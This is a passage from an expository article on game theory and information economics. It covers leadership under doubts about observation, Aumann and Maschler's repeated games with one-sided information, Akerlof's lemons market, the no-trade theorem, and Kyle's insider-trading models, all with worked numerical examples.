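| More than 50% | Italian | Thai |
| More than 25%, up to 50% | Italian or Thai | Italian or Thai |
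| 25% or less | Any | Any |

In the first row, each player expects the other to follow, so they go to different restaurants and get nothing. In the last row, the canteen is still possible, but arbitrarily small changes in the players' high-level beliefs can rule it out.

In some games, the leader prefers the same outcome whichever player leads. The two chains then reinforce each other, and both players choose that outcome for almost all hierarchies. These games include coordination games with one equilibrium that is best for everyone. If Ann and Bob both liked the Italian restaurant best, doubts about observation would be enough to make them both go there, without previous experience or agreement.

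It also includes zero-sum games that have an equilibrium without randomising. Penta and Zuazo-Garin adapt an example from a 1957 textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. With slightly different numbers, Ann's winnings from Bob in dollars are:

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays centre | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann plays up | 100 | −1 | −2 |
| Ann plays middle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ann plays down | −3 | −1 | 2 |

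Middle never loses money, but it never wins more than $1. If Ann thinks there is even a 3% chance that Bob will play left, she does better with up. Bob might play left if he expects down, Ann might play down if she expects right, and Bob might play right if he expects up. Every action is therefore rationalizable if it is common knowledge that neither player sees the other's choice.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's auxiliary games give a reason for caution. If Bob could see Ann's choice, she would lose $2 with up and $3 with down, so she would play middle. If Ann could see Bob's choice, he would play centre. Middle and centre are best replies to each other, so each step of either chain leads back to them. Caution is obviously right for a player who fears a leak, and Penta and Zuazo-Garin's result also covers players who share many levels of belief that no leak is possible.

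### Doubts about observation and doubts about payoffs

By contrast, both players could still go to the canteen if they had the kind of doubts about payoffs that Weinstein and Yildiz studied. Those doubts allow a state in which going there is best whatever the other player does, and a chain that starts from that state can lead both players there. When the only doubts are about observation, chains can start only from the outcomes that Ann or Bob would choose as leader.

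Players may well have both kinds of doubt. Penta and Zuazo-Garin acknowledge that adding every possible doubt about payoffs would bring back Weinstein and Yildiz's conclusion. But more limited doubts may change nothing. Suppose the numbers in the restaurant game were sums of money, and the players were unsure how much each values an extra dollar. No new chain could start from the canteen as long as it was common knowledge that both prefer more money to less.

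The contrast with Bagwell's result has a different explanation. In Penta and Zuazo-Garin's model, a player either sees the other's action correctly or sees nothing, so he never gets a signal he could dismiss as an error. Bagwell's claim also concerns games such as the duopoly, in which the leader would change her action if she knew the follower could not see it. For such games, Penta and Zuazo-Garin find only that the leader keeps her advantage when beliefs are close enough to common belief that the follower sees her action.

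### Experiments on the order of moves

According to standard theory, moving first makes no difference if the other player doesn't see the move before choosing. The economist David Kreps doubted this in 1990, after watching Stanford students play a coordination game in which each player preferred a different equilibrium. The student who moved first got their preferred equilibrium more than 70% of the time.

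Russell Cooper and colleagues tested the effect in 1993 with a game similar to the restaurant example without the canteen. The share of players who chose the action associated with their own preferred equilibrium was:

| | Row players | Column players |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose simultaneously | 62% | 65% |
| Row players choose first, unseen | 88% | 30% |

If we pair these players at random, they reach the row player's preferred equilibrium about 22% of the time when they choose simultaneously and about 62% of the time when the row player chooses first. The share of pairs that fail to coordinate also falls, from about 54% to about 35%.

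Penta and Zuazo-Garin explain this by the order of moves, which determines whose action could be seen. The first player cannot reverse their choice in response to a later one, so the only possible doubt is whether the second player saw the first player's choice. Under Penta and Zuazo-Garin's theorem, the first player then has the advantage, even if neither player sees the other's action.

In this game every step of the reasoning leads to the same action, so someone who stops after one or two steps chooses as a perfect reasoner would. This matters because real people may not follow the whole chain, given how many students failed at two steps in the dirty-faces experiments. Penta and Zuazo-Garin nevertheless present their theory only as an "as if" model of behaviour. The players may instead have treated the order of moves as a hint about which equilibrium to expect, and their choices are consistent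 with both explanations.

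## How long does an advantage last when using it gives it away?

When two players play each other many times, each can learn from the other's past actions. If Ann acts on private information about the payoffs, Bob may work out what she knows. In a zero-sum game, her information cannot hurt her, just as in a single play, but its benefit may shrink as Bob learns.

The theory of such games began in the early 1960s with reports by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, according to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015). In their model, chance picks one of several payoff tables at the start, and only Ann learns which. She and Bob then play that table repeatedly. Both see the actions after each round, but Bob does not see the payoffs, so he can learn which table they are playing only from Ann's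 actions.

Each player cares about the average payoff over a long series of rounds. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, give Aumann and Maschler's reasons for using the average. It suits players who do not know when the game will end or find it too much trouble to plan around exactly when that will be.

### Information that Ann should hide

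*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives three standard examples, each with two equally likely states. The stories here are new, but the payoffs are Renault's.

Suppose Ann poaches fish and Bob is a warden. One of two lakes holds all the fish, and only Ann knows which. Every night she visits one lake and he guards one. She wins a point from him if she visits the lake with the fish while he guards the other. In the morning he can tell from her footprints which lake she visited, but not whether she caught anything.

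If Ann goes straight to the fish on the first night, she wins half a point on average, because Bob has to guess which lake to guard. But he then learns from her footprints where the fish are, and he guards that lake every night from then on. If she tosses a coin each night to choose a lake, she wins only a quarter of a point a night on average, but Bob learns nothing, so she can keep winning at that rate.

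| Ann's plan for ten nights | First night | Nights 2 to 9 | Tenth night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the fish every night | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Toss a coin every night | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Toss a coin for nine nights, then go to the fish | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.275 |

The last night is an exception because Bob has no later night on which to use what he learns. Ann can guarantee an average of at most 1/2 over one night and 3/8 over two, and this maximum approaches 1/4 as the number of nights grows. Renault notes that in every game of this kind, adding rounds never raises the informed player's average.

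### Information that Ann should reveal

Suppose Ann walks home each night by one of two paths. One of them crosses private land, and only Ann knows which. Bob watches one path each night and can fine her a point if he catches her on the private one.

Ann would lose a quarter of a point per night if she ignored what she knows and chose a path at random, but she loses nothing if she takes the public path every night. Bob soon works out which path is private, which does not help him because he cannot fine her on the public one.

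### Information that Ann should partly reveal

In the third example, Ann knows how a hidden coin landed. In every round she points to heads or tails, and at the same time Bob guesses heads, guesses tails or passes. The coin stays as it is throughout. Ann's winnings are:

| | Bob guesses correctly | Bob guesses wrongly | Bob passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann points to the true side | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Ann points to the false side | 0 | 4 | −2 |

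If Ann always points to the true side, Bob notices this and guesses correctly from then on, so she wins nothing. If she points at random, he passes every time, and her gains and losses cancel out.

She can do better by choosing a side at the start and pointing to it in every round. She picks the true side with probability 3/4 and the false side with probability 1/4. After the first round, Bob thinks it 75% likely that she is pointing to the true side. If he guesses that side, he is wrong a quarter of the time and loses 1 on average. If he passes, he loses 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1 on average. If he guesses the other side, he loses 3 on average. Ann therefore wins an average of 1 per round.

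### The theorem

Let p be the probability Bob assigns to one of the two states, and let u(p) be Ann's equilibrium payoff in a single round if she ignores what she knows. This payoff equals the value of a game in which neither player knows the state and the payoffs are averaged over the two states, weighted by p. In the fishing game u(p) = p(1 − p), and in the game with two paths u(p) = −p(1 − p).

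Aumann and Maschler proved that Ann's long-run value is cav u(p), where cav u is the smallest concave function that is never below u. A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. The graph of cav u has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the graph of u.

| Bob's probability p | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
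| Fishing: u | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Fishing: cav u | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Paths: u | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Paths: cav u | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin: u | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin: cav u | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the fishing game, u is already concave, so Ann should reveal nothing. In the game with two paths, the string runs straight from p = 0 to p = 1, so she should move Bob's belief to one of those extremes. In the coin game, the string touches the graph at 1/4 and 3/4, the two beliefs her best plan produces.

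The "long-run value" here is an average payoff that Ann can guarantee, and Bob can hold her to, within any small margin of error. For each margin, each player has a single plan that works in every sufficiently long game, so neither needs to know how long the game will last.

The proof that Ann can get at least cav u(p) relies on splitting Bob's belief:

1. Choose some beliefs p₁, p₂, … and weights λ₁, λ₂, … that add up to one, so that the weighted average of the beliefs is p.
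2. Ann sends Bob one of several messages, using her first few actions as a code. If the state is k, she sends message s with probability λₛ × pₛ(k) / p(k), where p(k) and pₛ(k) are the probabilities that the beliefs p and pₛ give to that state. By Bayes' rule, message s then occurs with overall probability λₛ and moves Bob's belief to pₛ.
3. From then on she ignores the state and plays her best plan for the belief pₛ, which guarantees her u(pₛ) per round.

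Her average is therefore the weighted sum of the u(pₛ), since the first few rounds make no difference in the long run. The best she can do in this way is

$$\operatorname{cav}u(p)=\max\Big\{\sum_s \lambda_s\,u(p_s)\;:\;\sum_s\lambda_s\,p_s=p\Big\}$$

In the coin game, the weights are both 1/2 and the beliefs in heads are 3/4 and 1/4. If the coin shows heads, then under step 2 Ann points to heads with probability 1/2 × 3/4 ÷ 1/2 = 3/4, as in her plan above.

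### Why Ann cannot do better

Suppose Bob knows Ann's plan. He can then update his belief after every round and play his best action for that belief. Ann can earn more than u at his current belief only if her action depends on the state, and any such dependence moves his belief some distance on average.

But his belief cannot keep moving by large amounts. It stays between 0 and 1, and his average belief tomorrow always equals his belief today. The expected squares of all its changes therefore add up to at most p(1 − p). From this, Renault derives limits on Ann's average over T rounds, v_T(p):

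$$\operatorname{cav}u(p)\;\le\; v_T(p)\;\le\;\operatorname{cav}u(p)+\frac{M}{\sqrt T}\sum_k\sqrt{p(k)\,(1-p(k))}$$

M is the largest payoff in any of the tables, ignoring signs. In the fishing game, the last term is 1/√T, so Ann can average at most 0.35 over 100 nights and 0.26 over 10,000 nights.

An advantage that disappears from the average may still grow in total. Renault gives an example that Mertens and Zamir analysed in 1976, in which Ann's payoffs are:

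| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| State A: Ann plays up | 3 | −1 |
| State A: Ann plays down | −3 | 1 |
| State B: Ann plays up | 2 | −2 |
| State B: Ann plays down | −2 | 2 |

Ann's long-run average winnings per round are zero, whatever Bob's prior belief. But if the states are equally likely, her total winnings over T rounds are about 0.4 × √T when T is large. She wins about 4 over 100 rounds and about 40 over 10,000.

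### What Bob can do if he does not know Ann's plan

Bob cannot calculate his posterior belief unless he knows how Ann's actions depend on the state. He can still hold her to the long-run value by tracking what his average loss would have been in each state. In the fishing game, he records how much he would have lost per night, on average, if the fish were in the east lake and how much if they were in the west lake. He can calculate both averages from her footprints and his own past positions.

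If only one average is above 1/4, Bob guards that lake. If both are above 1/4, he guards each with a probability proportional to its excess over 1/4. A theorem David Blackwell published in 1956 implies that any excess shrinks to zero in both averages, so Bob loses an average of no more than 1/4 in the long run, wherever the fish are. Elon Kohlberg showed in 1975 that a rule of this type is optimal for the uninformed player in all of Aumann and Maschler's games.

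The scoring rule requires a payoff for every round, but some objectives don't assign one. For example, an investor may care about how much her profits fluctuate as well as their average. Castellon Koltun and colleagues studied payoffs that depend only on long-run behaviour, so changing any finite number of rounds makes no difference. They proved that the informed player can still guarantee exactly cav u by revealing information only once, at the start. Revealing it gradually would gain her nothing, because Bob could wait until she had finished and then play his best response.

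However, Bob may no longer have a single plan that works against all of Ann's plans. Castellon Koltun and colleagues construct a game in which he can hold her to cav u if he knows her plan but cannot guarantee this otherwise, so the game has no value.

### What better information is worth

Ann may have only a noisy signal of the state. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, proved that one signal gives the informed player at least as high a long-run value as another in every such game exactly when it is more informative in Blackwell's sense. But a more informative signal does not always raise her payoff. In the three examples, her long-run averages are:

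| What Ann knows | Fishing | Paths | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| A signal that is right three times in four | 0.25 | −0.19 | 1 |
| The state | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

Knowing where the fish are is worth nothing in the long run in the fishing game, but in the coin game a signal that is right three times in four is worth as much as perfect knowledge. Ann can point to the side her signal indicates, whereas if she knew the true side, she would have to make the errors deliberately.

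Lehrer and Rosenberg found that when signals partition the states, the only general restriction on the value of information is that a finer partition is never worth less than the one it refines. Any set of values that meets this condition matches some repeated game, whereas one-person decisions can produce only some of these sets.

### Why a ranking makes the problem easier

Ann sees everything Bob sees, so she can calculate his belief after every round. That belief sums up everything in the past that matters for the rest of the game. Since Bob knows that she knows the state, neither player needs to consider an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs.

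According to *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026), earlier work showed that the informed player never needs to randomise among more actions at any point in the game than there are possible states, and the uninformed player needs at most one more. This makes some large games practical to solve by computer. The result also covers games in continuous time. In one such game, a player heads for a target that only she knows, while a pursuer tries to infer the target from her movements and keep her away from it.

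Li, Hammar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conjectural Online Learning with First-order Beliefs in Asymmetric Information Stochastic Games* that when each player has some private information, the players' beliefs about the state diverge, so they must again form beliefs about each other's beliefs, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on without end. Most methods for computing solutions avoid this by assuming that one player sees everything or that all observations are public.

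Suppose Ann knows where the fish are, but Bob has privately read a report that affects how likely he thinks each lake is to hold them. Ann can no longer calculate his belief. Renault calls this a lack of information on "one and a half" sides. Even this small gap in Ann's knowledge can matter. In 1985, Sylvain Sorin and Shmuel Zamir described a game with this structure that has no long-run value.

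### When both players have private information

Aumann and Maschler also studied games in which the state has two independent parts, one known only to Ann and the other only to Bob. They found the highest average payoff that Ann can guarantee herself, and the lowest that Bob can hold her to, in every sufficiently long game.

Each guarantee is what that player would get by revealing information first and letting the other decide what to reveal in response. The two guarantees may differ because the second player sees the first one's message. In an example by Mertens and Zamir with four equally likely states, Ann can guarantee herself at most −1/4, while Bob cannot guarantee to hold her below 0. The game therefore has no long-run value in the strong sense.

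The players could still solve the game if they knew its length. Mertens and Zamir proved in 1971 that the value of the game with T rounds approaches a limit as T grows. But the players can no longer use one plan for all long games, so knowing the length can be as important as knowing the payoffs. According to Renault, Abraham Neyman showed in 2012 that the value can be anything between the two guarantees if the players have different information about the number of rounds.

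### When the state changes

Ann's information lasts longer if Bob's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose the fish can swim between the lakes during the day, and Ann always knows where they are:

| Conditions in the fishing game | Ann's long-run average |
|---|---|
| The fish never move | 0.25 |
| The fish stay where they are with probability 2/3 each day | 0.4 |
| The fish stay where they are with probability 1/2 each day | 0.5 |
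| The fish never move, but rain removes Ann's footprints before Bob sees them | 0.5 |

If the fish are equally likely to stay or move, Bob learns nothing about tonight from last night's footprints, so Ann can go straight to the fish every night. When the probability of staying, α, is between 1/2 and 2/3, her long-run average is α/(4α − 1). The average is much harder to calculate when α is closer to 1, and in 2018 Renault gave α = 0.9 as an open question.

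Ann may also be able to change the state herself. If she could secretly move the fish each day, she could choose their lake by coin toss and again win 0.5 per night. Economists call a player an informed controller if she always knows the state and everything the other player has observed, and the other player's actions affect neither the state nor what he observes. Renault proved that a long-run value exists whenever one player is an informed controller.

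Gensbittel, Oliu-Barton and Venel (2013), in *Existence of the uniform value in repeated games*, extended this to a controller who does not know the state exactly but is better informed than her opponent. They make three assumptions:

- Bob's information would tell Ann nothing more about the state.
- Ann can calculate what Bob believes about her beliefs.
- Only Ann's actions affect how those beliefs of his develop.

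Bob's beliefs about Ann's beliefs are necessary here because she may be uncertain too. Gensbittel and colleagues compare two information structures with the same two states. In both, Ann sees Bob's signal, her probability for the first state is 0, 1/2 or 1 equally often, and his is 1/4 or 3/4 equally often. The structures differ only in how often these beliefs occur together, shown here out of 24 cases:

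| | Ann's probability is 1 | Ann's probability is 1/2 | Ann's probability is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First structure, Bob's is 3/4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| First structure, Bob's is 1/4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Second structure, Bob's is 3/4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Second structure, Bob's is 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Gensbittel and colleagues construct a game in which a single play is worth 7/8 to Ann under the first structure and 11/12 under the second, although each player's information about the state is equally accurate in both.

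The assumption about control also matters. If Bob could influence what Ann observes, he might manipulate her knowledge of the state, as *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller* (2008) points out. Renault describes work from 2004 on games in which only one player's actions change the state and only Ann knows the payoff tables. In these games, a long-run value always exists if Ann changes the state, but may not exist if Bob does.

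Jean-François Mertens conjectured that a game's value always approaches a limit as the game gets longer, and that a better-informed player can always guarantee that limit. Bruno Ziliotto found counterexamples to both claims. His later paper, *Mertens conjectures in absorbing games with incomplete information* (2021), proves that both hold in games where the state can change at most once and each player receives a private signal about it at the start.

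## Why would anyone trade with someone who knows more?

The owner of a used car knows more about it than a buyer does, so an offer to sell can be a sign that something is wrong with the car. If buyers allow for this, the market can collapse even when every car in it is worth more to the buyers than to the owners. If people have no reason to trade except their different information, they should not trade. Economists therefore explain much of the trading in financial markets by assuming that some people buy and sell for reasons unrelated to what an asset is worth.

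### The used-car market

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used the example of second-hand cars. Bad ones are called "lemons" in American slang. Suppose a car's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A car of quality q is worth q to its owner and 1.5q to a buyer. Owners know the quality of their own cars, but buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at the same price.

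At a price p, only the owners of cars with a quality of p or less want to sell. The average quality of these cars is p/2, so a buyer gets a car worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p on average and loses a quarter of what he paid. Cutting the price does not help, because the best remaining cars leave the market:

| Price | Quality of the cars for sale | Average quality | Average worth to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
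| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.56 |
| 0.56 | 0 to 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Trade cannot happen at any price above zero. Economists call this problem adverse selection. The people most eager to accept an offer are the least profitable to deal with.

If the owners knew as little as the buyers, they would accept any price above 0.5, buyers would pay up to 0.75, and every car would be sold. If both sides knew each car's quality q, every car would be sold at a price between q and 1.5q. In both cases, the two sides together gain an average of 0.25 per car. When only the owners know the quality, no cars are sold, and both owners and buyers lose their share of this gain.

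The worst cars are the main reason trade fails. If an inspector removed every car below quality 0.1, the remaining cars up to quality 0.3 could sell at a price of 0.3, since their average quality would be 0.2 and their average worth to a buyer 0.3. Removing every car below 1/3 would let all the rest sell. Akerlof notes that merchants who can identify good cars and guarantee their quality can earn up to the difference between what a car is worth to a buyer and what it is worth to its owner.

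In insurance, the buyer usually knows more than the seller. If an insurer raises its premium, the healthiest customers leave first, which raises the average cost of those who stay. Akerlof cites a 1956 American survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65. Adverse selection could explain this drop, but so could retirement, because most medical insurance was group insurance, often tied to a job.

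### The no-trade theorem

Akerlof's buyers and sellers have a good reason to trade, because the cars are worth more to the buyers. Two investors who each hold the shares that suit them have no such reason. If one then receives good news about a company and the other bad news, it may seem that the first should buy from the second. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that they should not. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

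- Before the traders receive their private information, no trade could make one of them better off without making another worse off.
- No trader likes risk for its own sake.
- The traders agree on how likely each signal is in each state, although they may disagree about how likely the states are.
- When they trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is possible and that each of them is willing to make it.

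It follows that every trader is indifferent between trading and not trading. If they all dislike risk, there is no trade.

The proof resembles that of the agreement theorem:

1. Suppose it is common knowledge that everyone is willing to trade, and let P be the cell of the finest common coarsening that contains the true state. Each trader must then be willing in every one of her own cells inside P.
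2. Imagine that the traders had signed a contract in advance to make this trade if P occurred and otherwise to do nothing. No trader would expect to lose in any of her cells, so none would expect to lose on average.
3. If even one trader expected to gain, the contract would have made someone better off and nobody worse off, which the first assumption rules out.

The theorem still holds if the contract depends on the traders' signals as well as on the state, because traders who dislike risk and agree about what the signals mean would be at least as happy with a contract that paid the average amount for each state.

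Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a bet, which we can turn into a bet about an oil field. Bob pays Ann $1 if there is oil, and she pays him $1 if there is not. There are five possible rock formations:

| Formation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this formation with oil | 20% | 5% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Probability of this formation without oil | 5% | 15% | 5% | 5% | 20% |
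| Formations Ann cannot rule out | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 5 |
| Formations Bob cannot rule out | 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |

Suppose the true formation is 3. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance of oil, and Bob thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the field is dry. Each also knows that the other's information favours the bet. But they should consider what the other's acceptance would reveal:

1. In formation 1, Bob knows that oil is 80% likely, so he refuses.
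2. If Ann cannot rule out 1 and 2, Bob's acceptance would therefore tell her that the formation is 2, where oil is only 25% likely. She refuses.
3. In formation 5, Ann knows that oil is only 20% likely, so she refuses. If Bob cannot rule out 4 and 5, her acceptance would tell him that the formation is 4, where oil is 75% likely. He refuses.
4. Both can accept only in formation 3, where oil is exactly 50% likely. Neither expects to gain, and even a slight dislike of risk is enough to make them refuse.

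Milton Harris named this result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

Other versions of the theorem rely on different assumptions. According to *Learning and belief based trade*, the simplest assumes a common prior and a Nash equilibrium, and David Kreps and Jean Tirole extended it to traders who are indifferent to risk. Milgrom and Stokey replaced the equilibrium assumption with common knowledge that everyone prefers the trade.

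The theorem also challenges Hirshleifer's example of a person who secretly learns the state and sells claims to corn at the old price. Hirshleifer assumed that one person's trades are too small to affect the market. Milgrom and Stokey reply that a trader with new information is never too small, because other rational traders would infer the information from her attempt to sell. The price can then change without any trade. In one equilibrium of their model, price changes reveal all of the traders' combined information.

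### Why prices cannot reveal everything

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz argued that a competitive market with fully revealing prices has no equilibrium when information is costly. If some traders paid for research, each of them could save the money by reading the result from the price. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and a trader would gain by paying for research, provided it was not too expensive.

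Their solution is to add noise. In their model, the supply of a risky asset varies at random, so traders who see a high price cannot tell whether others have received good news or there is simply less of the asset for sale. Traders buy information until those who have paid for it are no better off than those who have not. When some traders are informed and others are not, the squared correlation between the price and what the informed traders know is

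$$1-\frac{e^{2ac}-1}{n}$$

Here a measures how much the traders dislike risk, c is the cost of the information, and n is the variance of the part of the asset's return that research can predict, divided by the variance of the part it cannot. If n is 1 and ac is 0.1, the squared correlation is 78%, and halving the cost raises it to 89%.

The amount of noise does not appear in the formula because more noise hides the information better, which makes research more profitable, so more traders buy information until the price is exactly as revealing as before. But with no noise, there is no equilibrium. Grossman and Stiglitz also show that trade falls toward zero as the noise does, because almost nobody buys information and the traders have almost the same beliefs.

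### Noise traders and the insider

Noise can also come from people who have to trade for their own reasons, such as someone who sells shares to pay for a house. Economists call them noise traders. Dow and Gorton (2006), in *Noise Traders*, describe their existence as a theoretical hypothesis.

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, showed how noise traders make it possible for others to trade with someone who knows more. His model has three kinds of participant:

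- The insider knows what a share will be worth, v, and chooses how many shares, x, to order.
- The noise traders order a random number of shares, u, which is unrelated to v.
- The market maker sees only the total order, x + u. He sets the price equal to the average value of the share given that total, and supplies or buys the shares needed to fill the orders.

A negative order is a sale. The insider does not see the noise traders' orders or the price before she chooses her order. Competition from other market makers keeps the market maker from profiting on average.

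Suppose v is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation σ_v = 10, and u is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_u = 50. To find an equilibrium, we can guess that the price is a linear function of the total order, p = 100 + λ(x + u), and check that the guess is consistent with what everyone does. Here λ is the price impact of each share ordered.

**The insider's order.** The noise traders' orders average zero, so the insider expects a profit of x(v − 100 − λx). This is highest when

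$$x=\beta\,(v-100),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

**The market maker's price.** The total order is β(v − 100) + u. With normal distributions, the best estimate of v rises with each extra share by the covariance between v and the total order, divided by the variance of the total order:

$$\lambda=\frac{\beta\sigma_v^2}{\beta^2\sigma_v^2+\sigma_u^2}$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u}=0.1,\qquad \beta=\frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_v}=5$$

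Each share ordered therefore moves the price by 0.1, and the insider orders five shares for every dollar by which the value differs from 100. If the share is worth 110, she buys 50. Her profit then depends on what the noise traders happen to do:

| Noise traders' order | Total order | Price | Insider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell 50 | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| None | 50 | 105 | 250 |
| Buy 50 | 100 | 110 | 0 |

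The insider earns an average profit of σ_vσ_u/2 = 250 across all possible values of the share. The noise traders lose the same amount, because their own orders move the price against them. The market maker loses money to the insider but recovers it from the noise traders, so he can afford to trade with both. The no-trade theorem does not apply, because the noise traders want to trade even though they expect to lose.

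In equilibrium, the insider's orders have the same variance as the noise traders' orders. Half the variance of the total order therefore comes from her information, and observing the price reduces an outsider's uncertainty about the value from a variance of 100 to 50.

If the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders doubled to 100, the price impact would halve to 0.05. The insider would double her orders and earn 500 on average, but the price would still reveal half of what she knows. Her profit would shrink towards zero as noise trading did.

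### Is this the only equilibrium?

Kyle proved that no other linear equilibrium exists, but left open whether there was one in which the insider's orders or the price followed a more complicated rule. Monteiro and Tourky (2026) proved in *The One-Period Kyle Model Has One Equilibrium* that there is not. This matters because economists estimate λ from market data to judge how costly it is to trade. If there were several equilibria, the model's prediction for λ could depend on which one the traders had reached.

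The proof begins with the most that noise traders can lose. Measure the value and the noise traders' order in standard deviations from their means, so that V and U each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let M be the price on the same scale as V, and Γ the noise traders' average loss, which equals the average of UM. Because the price is the best estimate of V, the averages of VM and M² are equal, so (2M − V)² has an average of 1. Then

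$$0\le \mathbb{E}\big[(2M-V-U)^2\big]=2-4\Gamma$$

and Γ can be at most 1/2, whatever rule the insider follows. In our example, this limit is 250. The loss reaches the limit only if the price is always halfway between V and −U's opposite, that is, M = (V + U)/2, which requires the insider's orders to rise in a straight line with the value.

Monteiro and Tourky then show that the noise traders' loss equals the insider's average profit if her orders never fall as the value rises and she never expects to lose. Both conditions hold in any equilibrium. Finally, they prove that her equilibrium profit must reach the limit, so her rule must be Kyle's.

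The result depends on the normal distributions. Monteiro and Tourky cite a version by Cho and El Karoui in which the asset has only two possible values. That version also has a single equilibrium, but the price is far from a linear function of the total order.

### Spreading trades over time

An insider who can trade more than once has a reason to hold back, because moving the price today makes her later trades less profitable. Kyle studied this by dividing the trading day into rounds. The market maker sees the total order in each round and remembers the earlier ones. If the noise traders' orders over the whole day still have a standard deviation of 50, Kyle's equations give:

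| Rounds of trading | Insider's average profit | Share of the variance still hidden at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 50% |
| 2 | 310 | 35% |
| 4 | 365 | 22% |
| Continuous trading | 500 | 0 |

In the first of two rounds, the insider reveals only 31% of the variance, compared with 50% when there is a single round. With continuous trading, she earns exactly twice as much as in a single round, even though the price reflects everything she knows by the end of the day. Her trades are small compared with the noise traders', but unlike theirs, they keep pushing the price in the same direction.

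With continuous trading, the price impact stays at 0.2 throughout the day. If it were going to fall from 0.2 to 0.1, the insider could buy 100 shares gradually, raising the price by 20 and paying an average of 10 above the starting price. She could then sell them gradually at an average of 15 above the starting price, because her sales would lower the price by only 10. This would earn her 500 without using any information, and larger trades would earn her more. If the impact were going to rise, she would want to use all her information beforehand. Neither a fall nor a rise is consistent with equilibrium.

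In the fishing game, Ann could use her knowledge every night if rain washed away her footprints. Noise traders hide an insider's trades in a similar way, but only partly, so her advantage still runs out. In Kyle's model, the insider also knows when the value will become public and has to use her information before then. *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* studies an announcement that comes at a random time, which removes this fixed deadline and makes it unclear whether she will ever reveal all her information.

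### Rival insiders

Now suppose there is one round of trading and two insiders both know the value. If the other insider orders x′ shares, each wants to maximise x(v − 100 − λ(x + x′)). As in the duopoly, each ignores the loss that her own orders cause the other by moving the price. Each orders (v − 100)/(3λ), so together they order more than a single insider would at the same price impact. Repeating the calculation for N insiders gives

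$$\lambda=\frac{\sqrt N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{\sigma_v}{\sigma_u}$$

| Insiders who know the value | Price impact | Joint profit | Profit of each | Share of the variance still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.094 | 236 | 118 | 33% |
| 7 | 0.066 | 165 | 24 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 0.063 | 157 | 20 | 11% |

A second insider reduces the joint profit by 14 but the first insider's profit by 132. The table also shows how noise traders resolve Grossman and Stiglitz's problem. If learning the value cost 20, seven people would find it worthwhile, but an eighth would not, because the exact profit for each of eight insiders is 19.6. With seven insiders, one eighth of the value's variance would stay hidden.

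Insiders may also know different things. In 1996, Douglas Foster and S. Viswanathan described a model in which each insider knows one part of an asset's value and trades over several rounds. Choi and Larsen (2026), in *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders*, gave the first proof that this model has an equilibrium. In each round, an insider trades in proportion to the difference between her part and the market's current estimate of it. Choi and Larsen also proved that, as the rounds become more frequent, this equilibrium approaches one already known for continuous trading.

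Suppose the value is 100 plus two independent parts, each with a variance of 50. Ann knows the first part and Bob the second. If there is only one round, Ann expects Bob's order to be zero on average, so she trades on her part as a lone insider would, and Bob does the same with his. Together they order as many shares as one insider who knew both parts, so their joint profit is 250, or 125 each. If both learned both parts, each would earn less, only 118, because they would compete to use the same information.

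With two rounds, the differences are larger:

| Insiders | Hidden after the first round | Hidden after the second round | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One who knows the value | 69% | 35% | 310 |
| Two who both know the value | 44% | 15% | 285 |
| Two who each know a separate part | 67% | 37% | 310 |

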